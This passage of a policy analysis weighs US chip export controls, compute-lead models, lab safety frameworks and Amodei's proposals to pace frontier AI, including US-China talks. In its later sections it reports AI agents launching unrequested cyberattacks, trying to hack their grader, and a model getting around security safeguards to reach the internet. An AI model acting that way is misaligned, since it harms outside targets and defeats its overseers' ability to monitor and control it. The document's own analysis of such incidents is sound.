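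Selling China many chips would not give Washington much power in a crisis. McGuire told Mallaby that stopping exports would take a few years to have an effect, because the chips already delivered would keep working. If the aim is to make China dependent on American chips, renting them out works better than selling them, because the owner can end access at once.

### How much would sales reduce the compute ratio?

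The number of chips sold matters more than whether sales are allowed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the real question was whether the United States would sell China a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million.

In October 2025, IFP modelled how selling the B30A to China would affect the American lead. It assumed that in 2026 American companies would design chips equal to 6.89 million B300s, with three-quarters going to American buyers and the rest to allied countries, and that Chinese companies would make the equivalent of 167,000. With no exports or smuggling to China, the United States would get the equivalent of 5.17 million B300s, 31 times China's total.

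Each scenario then adds to China's total. If smugglers obtain 4 per cent of the American chips, or 276,000, China has 443,000 and the ratio falls to 11.7x. The table lists several results, with the lead that each ratio, if it lasted, would produce under the earlier formula.

| Scenario for 2026 | Ratio of new compute | Lead at 16x growth a year | Lead at 50x growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exports or smuggling | 31x | 15 months | 11 months |
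| Smuggling at the 2024 rate | 11.7x | 11 months | 8 months |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0x | 6 months | 4 months |
| China buys 45%, and Nvidia makes more for other customers | 2.4x | 4 months | 3 months |
| China buys 45%, and Nvidia cannot make more | 1.7x | 2 months | 2 months |

In the most extreme case, in which all American chip companies sell to China, China adds slightly more compute than the United States. The 26 per cent figure is the share of Nvidia's revenue that came from China before the 2022 controls, so it is a reasonable guess for normal trade. The 45 per cent figure assumes that China would stockpile chips, as it did with foreign chipmaking tools in 2024.

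The think tank's December study of the H200 found something similar. It estimated that the American advantage in new compute would be 21x to 49x without exports or smuggling, and that unlimited H200 sales would cut it to between 6.7x and 1.2x. Much of the spread arises because Nvidia's newer chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers and the H200 cannot, so the H200 falls further behind if developers learn to use 4-bit calculation well.

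These projections assumed that Beijing would let companies buy. IFP noted that China had banned weaker American chips, but expected Chinese companies to buy large numbers of the H200 because Huawei had nothing comparable. The companies did want the H200, as IFP expected, but their government did not let them buy it in large numbers.

The January cap would also have limited the damage. On the assumptions of the B30A study, a million H200s on top of smuggling would have reduced the ratio from 11.7x to about 7x, shortening the lead by roughly two months at 16x growth and a month and a half at 50x. The 90,000 or so that Nvidia sold in the quarter to October would have reduced it only to about 11x. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that sales up to the same cap would have raised China's total processing power by more than 250 per cent over the amount projected for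 2026. That would have been an enormous gain for China, but a ratio of about 7x would still have left the United States well ahead.

In December 2026, Rhodium Group looked further ahead, using two scenarios to compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. In the "transactional" scenario, Trump makes deals with China and channels Chinese demand for rented chips through American cloud companies. In the other, Washington strictly enforces the controls and withdraws the H200 licences.

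| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

Strict enforcement gives the United States the larger advantage however fast Chinese chip production grows. By 2030 it adds about four or five months to the US lead if production grows slowly, and about two if it grows quickly.

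Huang would object that the speed of Chinese production depends on US policy. If he is completely right, strict controls make Chinese chipmaking grow quickly and deals keep it slow. The ratio in 2030 is then 5x under either policy, and strict controls still give the larger lead in 2027. Deals would protect the lead better only after 2030, when a China with more factories would keep gaining. Even on Huang's assumptions, then, someone who expects powerful AI by 2028 should prefer strict controls, though someone who expects it in 2040 might not.

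Rhodium Group says the two camps disagree about self-improving AI. Anthropic and its allies expect it to make a lead decisive, while Huang treats it as another step in ordinary technical progress. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between its scenarios, with Trump unwilling to commit fully to either.

### Is it inconsistent to oppose safety rules and favour chip sales?

Alexander noticed that some of the people who warn most loudly that safety rules will make America lose the race with China, including Sacks, also want to sell China chips. He estimated in Astral Codex Ten that large chip sales would threaten the American lead far more than safety rules would, so he suspected that these people were repeating a familiar story about regulation rather than comparing the two threats.

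Alexander applies the same test to other arguments for selling. Some people say that the controls help China because scarcity makes its engineers more efficient. Alexander replies that the same reasoning would favor heavy safety rules for American developers, who would then also have to make do with fewer chips. Others say that too large a lead would frighten China into trying harder. But anyone who wants a small lead for that reason cannot object that safety rules would shrink it.

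The best defence of Sacks is that he judges the race by market share, which makes his support for chip sales consistent with his opposition to burdensome regulation. He has said that the United States has won if American chips and models have 80 per cent of the world market in five years. Chip sales increase that share, and burdensome regulation could reduce it by delaying American products or making them harder to use.

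If market share matters and a few months' lead in models does not, then losing a few days of lead to safety testing cannot matter either. Sacks could still object to a six-month delay that sends customers to a Chinese rival, or to rules that discourage hospitals and small businesses from using AI. Alexander also worries about the latter. But the laws in California and New York mostly require disclosure, and it is hard to see how that would lead a customer in India or the Gulf to choose Huawei.

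## Do American developers spend their lead on safety?

Chip controls answer the China objection only if American developers use some of the resulting lead for safety practice. Whether they would do that without a law depends on what a leading developer gains by being careful and which rivals it worries about most.

### How a lead makes room for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known model of this problem. In the model, several developers compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a developer down, so the one with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

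A developer values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. If e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, the developer does not mind who wins.

Suppose two developers both know that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the rival can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff then equals that level. If the rival stays behind, its payoff is (1 − e) × s. The rival gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is at most Δ ÷ e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the rival a reason to overtake.

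With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.1 allows a 10 per cent chance of a safe outcome, and a lead of 0.6 allows 60 per cent. With an enmity of 0.5, the smaller lead allows 20 per cent and the larger one allows complete safety. The model supports Amodei's premise that a clear leader can take more care. But halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead, and chip controls do not reduce it.

Armstrong and his colleagues also found that more developers or better information about rivals can make the race more dangerous. Developers who know they are level with a competitor cut safety to almost nothing.

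### Why a lead might not help

The leader in this model wants a lead only in order to win, so it puts the whole surplus into safety. Real developers have other uses for a lead. A better AI system brings in customers and investment as soon as it is on sale, and the government may want the largest military advantage it can get. A company that expects AI to speed up its own research has another reason not to slow down, because a small lead might grow into a large one.

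In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager modelled how subsidising one developer's compute affects safety when developers divide their spending between safety and performance. A large enough subsidy could make a disaster extremely unlikely, but subsidising a developer that was only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often made the outcome less safe.

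Export controls make compute more expensive for one side instead of cheaper for the other, so the comparison is loose. Still, the result suggests that a modest advantage for a slightly more careful country could do harm. Anthropic's evidence that Chinese developers publish fewer safety tests and have weaker safeguards suggests that American developers are more careful, though nobody has measured whether the difference is large enough to avoid that harm.

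The follower may also take greater risks than the leader. In the two-developer race above, it can win only with a lower level of safety. The economist Luís Cabral found a related pattern in a 2003 model of research races. Under some conditions, the leader picks the safer project and the follower picks the riskier one. Chip controls could therefore make American developers more careful and Chinese ones less so. That matters most if the Chinese developers can still catch up, or if a model can be dangerous without being the best in the world.

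### The nearest rival is usually American

The main objection to Amodei's premise is that American developers race mostly against one another. In November 2026 he wrote that they are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Suppose the model has a third developer. The leading American developer is 0.05 ahead of another American company, with an enmity of 0.25 between them, and 0.5 ahead of the best Chinese developer, with an enmity of 1. The American rival limits the leader's safety to 0.05 ÷ 0.25, or 0.2, while the Chinese rival would allow 0.5 ÷ 1, or 0.5. The leader must keep to the lower limit or lose to the other American company.

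The table shows the highest safety level the leader can sustain, before and after stronger chip controls raise its lead over the Chinese developer to 0.8. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the domestic rival sets the lower limit.

| | Lead over China of 0.5 | Lead over China of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| American developers compete freely | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One law sets the same safety level for both | 0.5 | 0.8 |

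Stronger export controls add to safety only if the law is in place. The law keeps American companies from gaining an advantage over each other by cutting back on safety, and a longer lead over China allows the law to be stricter.

This supports Amodei's earlier reply that a law could bind all American developers, but it also makes his case for chip controls depend on a law that Congress has not passed. Goodwill between companies, which Amodei relied on in Davos, could partly replace the law because it reduces the enmity between them.

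### The competitor clauses

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a version of their safety framework that let the company relax its protections if other developers did not apply similar ones.

| Framework | What triggers the clause | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer reaches, or is about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk to the world | Lower its own required safeguards, while acknowledging the overall risk and urging the US government to act |
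| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its safeguards, if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it announces the change and it stays more protective than the other developer |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Decide not to adopt some of the protections itself |

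None of these clauses names China or any particular company, so a reckless American developer could trigger them as easily as DeepSeek could. A lead over China delays when a Chinese developer can trigger Anthropic's or OpenAI's clause, because the developer first has to build a model with the dangerous capability. But an American rival a few months behind would build one sooner.

The clauses have a reasonable justification. If a dangerous capability is already available without safeguards, one more developer's safeguards prevent less harm. But each developer judges for itself when this has happened, and can save money by deciding that it has. OpenAI limits the damage by requiring itself to remain more careful than the other developer, although two companies could still take turns lowering their standards if each misjudged the other.

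In February 2026 Anthropic went further and withdrew its promise to halt the development of its models if they outpaced its safety procedures, according to Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026). The company explained that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Again it did not limit the argument to Chinese developers.

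Time magazine reported that the revised policy still promised a delay if Anthropic's leaders thought the company was ahead in the AI race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. This comes closer than any of the older clauses to a promise to use a lead for safety. But Anthropic would have to be ahead of everyone, so the condition would not be met if OpenAI or Google were level with it, however far behind Chinese companies were.

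### Why Amodei asked for slower progress

Seven months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He feared that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

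His other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that similar but milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

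In 2023 he thought a slowdown made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By September 2026 he thought models provided plenty of useful evidence, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that they had, but he did not ask them to stop training.

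His plan had three parts:

- Each developer gives independent evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that its own employees have.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

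Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first part. The other parts depended on its competitors and on governments, which fits the objection that a company racing against close rivals is limited in what it can do alone. Anthropic had earlier said that a pause by one developer would mainly change who was in front, according to a newsletter quoted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's essay.

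People at other companies felt the same pressure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thought no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared standards (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Staff at the leading developers also signed an open letter asking for ways to pace frontier AI development, and Anthropic endorsed the letter (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

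### The proposed speed limits

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five principles for a law: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a broader rule to pace the frontier.

The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a developer finishes a model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones. During that time, the developer cannot use the model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Because the restriction is on AI research, the developer could in principle still sell the model, so the wait slows research without necessarily reducing revenue.

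Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model from AI Futures Project to estimate how much a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay progress. The wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The delay can exceed a single waiting period because the wait applies to one model after another. Lifland calls both estimates highly uncertain.

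The broader rule would stop a developer from training or using a model that passed a given level of capability unless its safety and security had improved to match. Parekh notes that in September Amodei had also considered limiting the compute developers use for capabilities research. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, while a compute limit only slows the company down.

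Lifland favours the limit on compute. Nobody yet knows how to judge reliably whether a very capable model is safe, so a rule that depends on such judgements will lead to disputes that the agency may decide wrongly. A compute limit would be easier to define, but it would give up some of the advantage that chip controls are supposed to protect. If American developers halved their research compute and Chinese developers did not, the American lead would shrink by two to three months, by the earlier formula.

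### Can the United States slow down alone?

In his September essay, Amodei argued that developers in democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). Beyond that point, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking tools, and to crack down on smuggling and overseas rental, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

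Amodei thought these measures would significantly widen the American lead over the next three to five years, according to a quotation in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Under this plan, the controls determine how much time American developers can give to safety.

Rhodium Group argues that if recursive self-improvement is powerful and dangerous enough that its pace must be limited, the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows down too. By this argument, someone who wants strict safety rules at home has a reason to want the strictest possible chip controls. Hal Brands makes a related argument in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) that a country considering pacing AI must also secure restraint from China.

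If the waiting period delayed the most important American systems by 3.5 to 5 months and left Chinese developers unaffected, it would use up half or more of a seven-month lead, the average that Epoch AI has measured since 2023. The earlier estimate was that the controls account for four to five months of the Chinese lag. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that the controls could offset the delay from about one such rule. The lead might shrink by less, because Chinese developers who learn from American models would also progress more slowly.

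The American lead is too short to provide all the time Amodei wants. He hoped for an extra year or two, but he put the lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Even in Rhodium Group's strict-enforcement scenario, the 12x compute ratio in 2027 implies a lead of only 8 to 11 months. To get two years, he would need a much longer lead or Chinese cooperation.

Lifland thinks the shortfall is far greater. He expects that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far more than any American lead over China will provide. He complains that the November essay hardly mentions international coordination and seems to imply that the United States can make the risks very small alone. If Lifland is right, chip controls can gain some useful time but cannot replace an international agreement.

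Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is more sympathetic to Amodei on this point. According to his summary, Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to hold China back, has to balance the risk of losing against the risk of an accident, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also now supports the Chip Security Act, in addition to the MATCH and OVERWATCH bills he supported in June. Mowshowitz agrees with all of this, although he considers Anthropic's own standard for adequate safety far too low.

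Bauschard objects that the word "lead" is too vague for Amodei's argument. A country can be ahead in frontier models, cyberattacks, robotics or putting AI to use, and its lead may be larger in some of these than in others. A three-month slowdown, for example, would end the American lead in general ability but leave about half of the lead in cybersecurity, based on estimates from Raschka and Epoch AI.

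### The responses to Amodei's plan

Sam Altman agreed within hours that the industry should pace the frontier, and promised to admit independent evaluators to OpenAI too (Reece 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right" (Grech 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Demis Hassabis's support was more cautious, according to Goertzel (2026, *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*).

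Altman's promise had some substance because outsiders could check whether OpenAI kept it, while Musk's reply committed him to nothing. Grech notes that after President Trump rejected the idea, neither man had publicly defended it by 17 September.

Trump said that pacing would hand China a competitive advantage, and two days after the essay appeared he called its premise a "sick conspiracy". He did not consider whether chip controls could make up for the lost time. His former AI adviser, David Sacks, had taken a similar line on regulation in August, when he mocked Amodei for wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that license American drivers. Kahn answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

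The administration later accepted part of the plan. Amodei wrote in November that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of AI companies signed, recommended steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. Evaluators can report that a company is moving recklessly, but they do not slow it down.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei's November essay. They called for limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Developers would raise these limits only as they proved their safeguards. Parekh points out that the proposal includes no waiting period and gives government no role in enforcement. Without enforcement, each company would still have to trust its rivals to keep to the limits, the weakness Amodei's law is meant to remove.

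In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist David Karpf thinks that Amodei should not be the one to set the pace. He accepts that Amodei is sincere and right about commercial pressure, but notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way.

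Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cited as a precedent, have power because the government sends them and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who works inside Anthropic and earns much less than its employees might end up applying for a job there. Karpf compares this to the relationship between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor Arthur Andersen.

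Seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to halt, which supports Karpf's point about revision. The November proposals answer part of his criticism, because they would give a government agency the power to stop any company, including Anthropic, from training a model. But a conflict of interest remains, because a company that helps write the capability thresholds may choose ones it expects to pass. Legislators therefore have reason to take advice from people who do not sell AI, whatever they think of Amodei's motives.

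### What developers have given up so far

Several developers slowed down in 2026, but most did so after something had gone wrong. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, according to Kahn. *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 21 August while the company studied signs of misalignment. In September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards to reach the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

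Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it reported in late July, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). It used the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the sealed environments where it tests models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features.

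These measures did use up some of the companies' lead. OpenAI said its extra monitoring added about 20 per cent to the compute used by the systems it monitors. If that applied to all of its compute, OpenAI would lose 17 to 24 days of lead by the earlier formula, but the actual loss is smaller because the company monitors only part of its work. However, both companies had urgent reasons to stop, and even a developer with no lead might have stopped after its own models attacked someone.

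A better example of a developer using its lead for safety is Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding software vulnerabilities, from the public. The Next Web reports both the decision and the model's later release. Withholding the model protected people only while no rival offered the same skill to everyone, so it would have done little good if Anthropic had not been ahead. But Anthropic needed to be ahead of OpenAI and Google as well as Chinese developers, and although it gave up public sales, it did not halt its research.

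The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November looks more like the plan he described in 2025. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident prompted the decision. The company also adopted a trial version of the speed limit, under which it waits 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on more capable ones.

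Six weeks would be nearly a quarter of a six-month lead over China, or half of a three-month lead over an American rival. But Anthropic has not stopped its other research, and in Lifland's model the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of most white-collar work by about four.

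Some readers doubted that Anthropic was giving up even that much. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and was moving on to later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could settle the question, which is a good reason to have them whatever one thinks of Karpf's objections.

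The delay also has to be weighed against Anthropic's overall speed. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites METR's estimate that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if Anthropic stopped completely for six weeks, it would make as much progress in a year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the previous year's pace.

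Amodei mentioned the gaps between companies and countries to show how much a six-week delay mattered, but he did not say that the lead over China had made the delay possible. One commenter suggested that American developers felt freer to slow down because they had made distillation harder and Chinese companies were starting to fall behind. The timing fits, since Chinese developers began to miss deadlines that autumn. But OpenAI had also slowed down by then, which reduced the risk of losing ground to an American rival and could explain the decision equally well.

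So far, no developer has clearly given up development time because it was ahead of China. Anthropic's delay shows that a leading company will make a small sacrifice without being forced to by an accident, an example Amodei did not have in 2025. The delay may also have done less commercial harm than people expected. Heath had thought that investors would react strongly to a pause by a listed company. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

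Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. If OpenAI or Google releases a stronger model before then, Anthropic will have to decide whether to keep waiting.

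## Do export controls help or hinder an agreement with China to slow down?

If Lifland is right that making very capable AI safe will take years, no American lead will be long enough to finish the work, and China will have to slow down too. Some of Amodei's critics think chip controls make that less likely, because they give Beijing a reason to hurry and to distrust American talk about safety. Defenders reply that the controls give Washington something to bargain with and a way to check whether China keeps its word.

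### How controls could feed the race

Bauschard accepts that the United States can't stop developing AI while China continues, but he objects to an overwhelming American lead. Amodei calls this lead a buffer, while Bauschard thinks Beijing could see it as a "closing window", a last chance to act before the American advantage becomes permanent. He also finds a contradiction in Amodei's September essay, which warns that AI systems may escape human control but treats them as obedient tools of governments when discussing China. If they might escape, a country could win the race and still not control the systems it had built.

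Chinese officials describe the controls as an attempt to hold their country back. The day after BIS announced its rule on overseas rental in November 2026, a foreign ministry spokesman called it "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

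Chinese scholars are more concerned with the effect on cooperation. Xiao argues in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that treating China only as a rival leaves less room to work together on shared risks. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that a cycle of retaliation could undermine the two governments' talks on AI. In one such exchange, American officials considered security reviews of Chinese models, while a Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

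In Fortune, the Western-trained academics Babic and Wong (2026) call the "AI race" a misnomer and accuse Amodei of stoking an arms race abroad while emphasising safety at home.

Official protests are weak evidence that the controls have made China race harder, since Beijing would object to them whatever their effect. China's drive for its own chips began eight years before the controls, and its AI companies would compete with one another even without American pressure. But even if the controls slow Chinese developers down, they could still make Beijing less willing to accept limits, because it would suspect that Washington wanted those limits in order to stay ahead.

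### When a lead invites an attack

A government that expects its rival to gain a permanent advantage may decide to act first. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report from FP Analytics, Foreign Policy magazine's research arm, on what Beijing might do if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI. Chinese leaders could move against Taiwan, attack American interests, or disrupt the American AI effort directly.

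A simple condition describes the decision. Sabotage is worthwhile if

(p₁ − p₂) × L > C

where p₁ is the chance that the rival's lead becomes permanent, p₂ is that chance after the sabotage, L is the loss from living under a dominant rival, and C is the cost of the sabotage, including retaliation. Suppose Chinese leaders put the chance at 5 per cent and think sabotage would halve it. They would then accept a cost of up to 2.5 per cent of L. If a longer American lead raised the chance to 40 per cent, they would accept a cost of up to 20 per cent.

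*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) builds a theory of deterrence on this reasoning. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called the theory mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate AI, its rivals can spy on the project, then secretly damage its training runs with cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. Each state knows this, which should deter it from trying.

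The three authors thought this kind of deterrence already existed and wanted to make it more stable. They recommended that states make clear what would provoke them, build large data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough of their projects to avoid a mistaken attack. They also supported tracking AI chips as carefully as governments track nuclear material, mainly to keep the chips from terrorists and rogue states.

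Their theory implies that Amodei's plan could provoke Chinese sabotage. China has little reason to attack over a lead of a few months that developers use for testing, but according to the theory, a rival would be likely to sabotage a lead that might become permanent. In a January 2025 essay, Amodei hoped for a "unipolar" world in which a temporary American lead might last. Chinese strategists can read that essay, and they have no obvious reason to believe that the United States would use its lead for safety and then stop.

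Controls may also give China less to lose from a war over Taiwan. TSMC's factories there make the chips that American developers depend on and that China mostly cannot buy. If a war destroyed those factories, the United States would lose far more computing power than China would.

Deterrence has its own weaknesses. It works only if each government can tell how close the other is to a dangerous lead, which is hard because AI research inside a company shows few outward signs. A cyberattack might delay a training run by only a few weeks. Bombing a data centre in the United States would risk nuclear war, so C would be enormous. Secret sabotage is therefore much more likely than an open attack.

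China's known responses to the chip controls have mostly been commercial, such as refusing H200s. That is what one would expect while the American lead is three to seven months. The danger would be greater if the United States gained the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants, or if AI systems began to improve themselves so quickly that even a short lead might be decisive. If American developers visibly slowed down, and outside evaluators confirmed it, Beijing would have less to fear from the same lead.

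### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that he expected only strong evidence of danger to move both governments, and that finding that evidence should be the "number one task" of people who wanted a pause. As he understood it, the Chinese side had shown little interest in American attempts to discuss AI safety.

The US and Chinese governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to Sun (2026) in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*. They went further in 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Specialists consulted by Stanford's DigiChina project after the Beijing meeting were unsure how much the new channels for dialogue would achieve (*What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*).

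By September OpenAI's agents had carried out their unrequested cyberattacks, and Amodei had called for a slowdown. Xi said in Washington that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. The two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) judged that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

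Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

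In Shenzhen, on 19 November, the leaders agreed on two more points:

- **Guardrails.** Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day he said in a speech that he would not allow strong regulation (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)).
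- **Military use.** Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Trump and Xi made no breakthrough on chips. Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that American developers had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi will probably meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

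None of these agreements slows AI development. A country can keep humans in charge of its missiles and still train models as fast as it likes. Amodei's prediction has held up fairly well, because growing evidence of danger has persuaded the two governments to talk but not to pause. Surprisingly, Xi now sounds more willing than Trump to accept limits. But he gives up little by saying this, and China would gain if the country in the lead slowed down.

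The chip controls did not stop the talks. In October China's commerce ministry protested against an American order for civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, but in the same statement it asked Washington to make good use of the AI dialogue (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)). Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen three days after BIS announced the rental rule. The controls may have reduced what Xi was willing to offer, but agreements this modest are poor evidence either way.

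### Do talks go better from a large lead?

Anthropic argues that AI safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead, because the lead gives it more influence. Chinese commentary before the September summit supports this a little. Asia Times (2026) reported that commentators claimed Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. A Chinese government that believed this would have a reason to wait for better terms.

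The timing of the talks does not support Anthropic's view, since most of the progress came in 2026, when Chinese models were unusually close to American ones by several measures. The evidence from nuclear history is mixed. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control and kept working on its own. The two countries first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, when they were near parity. But in 1963, when the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, they agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war the year before, which fits Amodei's view that governments need a scare.

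A small game shows why a lead could work in both directions. Suppose each government values a mutual slowdown at 10 and a mutual race at 4. Racing while the other slows is worth 6, and slowing while the other races is worth 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, because each side does best by cooperating, but only if the other cooperates too. If p is the chance that the other side will slow down, slowing is the better choice when

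10p > 6p + 4(1 − p)

which means that p must be above 50 per cent.

If the United States has a lead, Chinese cheating does it less harm, so slowing while China races is worth 3 to the United States instead of 0. China would be even further behind if the United States cheated, so slowing while the United States races is worth −2 to China. A lead may also make racing more attractive to the United States, so the last row adds 2 to both US payoffs from racing.

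| | Trust the United States needs | Trust China needs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country leads | 50% | 50% |
| An American lead protects it against cheating | 20% | 60% |
| The lead also makes racing more rewarding | 60% | 60% |

Anthropic's argument fits the middle row, where the lead makes American leaders much more willing to risk an agreement, although China becomes warier. In the last row, both governments are harder to persuade than at parity. Trump's behaviour looks more like the last row. ChinaTechNews reported that he was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A president who feared accidents more might use the same lead very differently.

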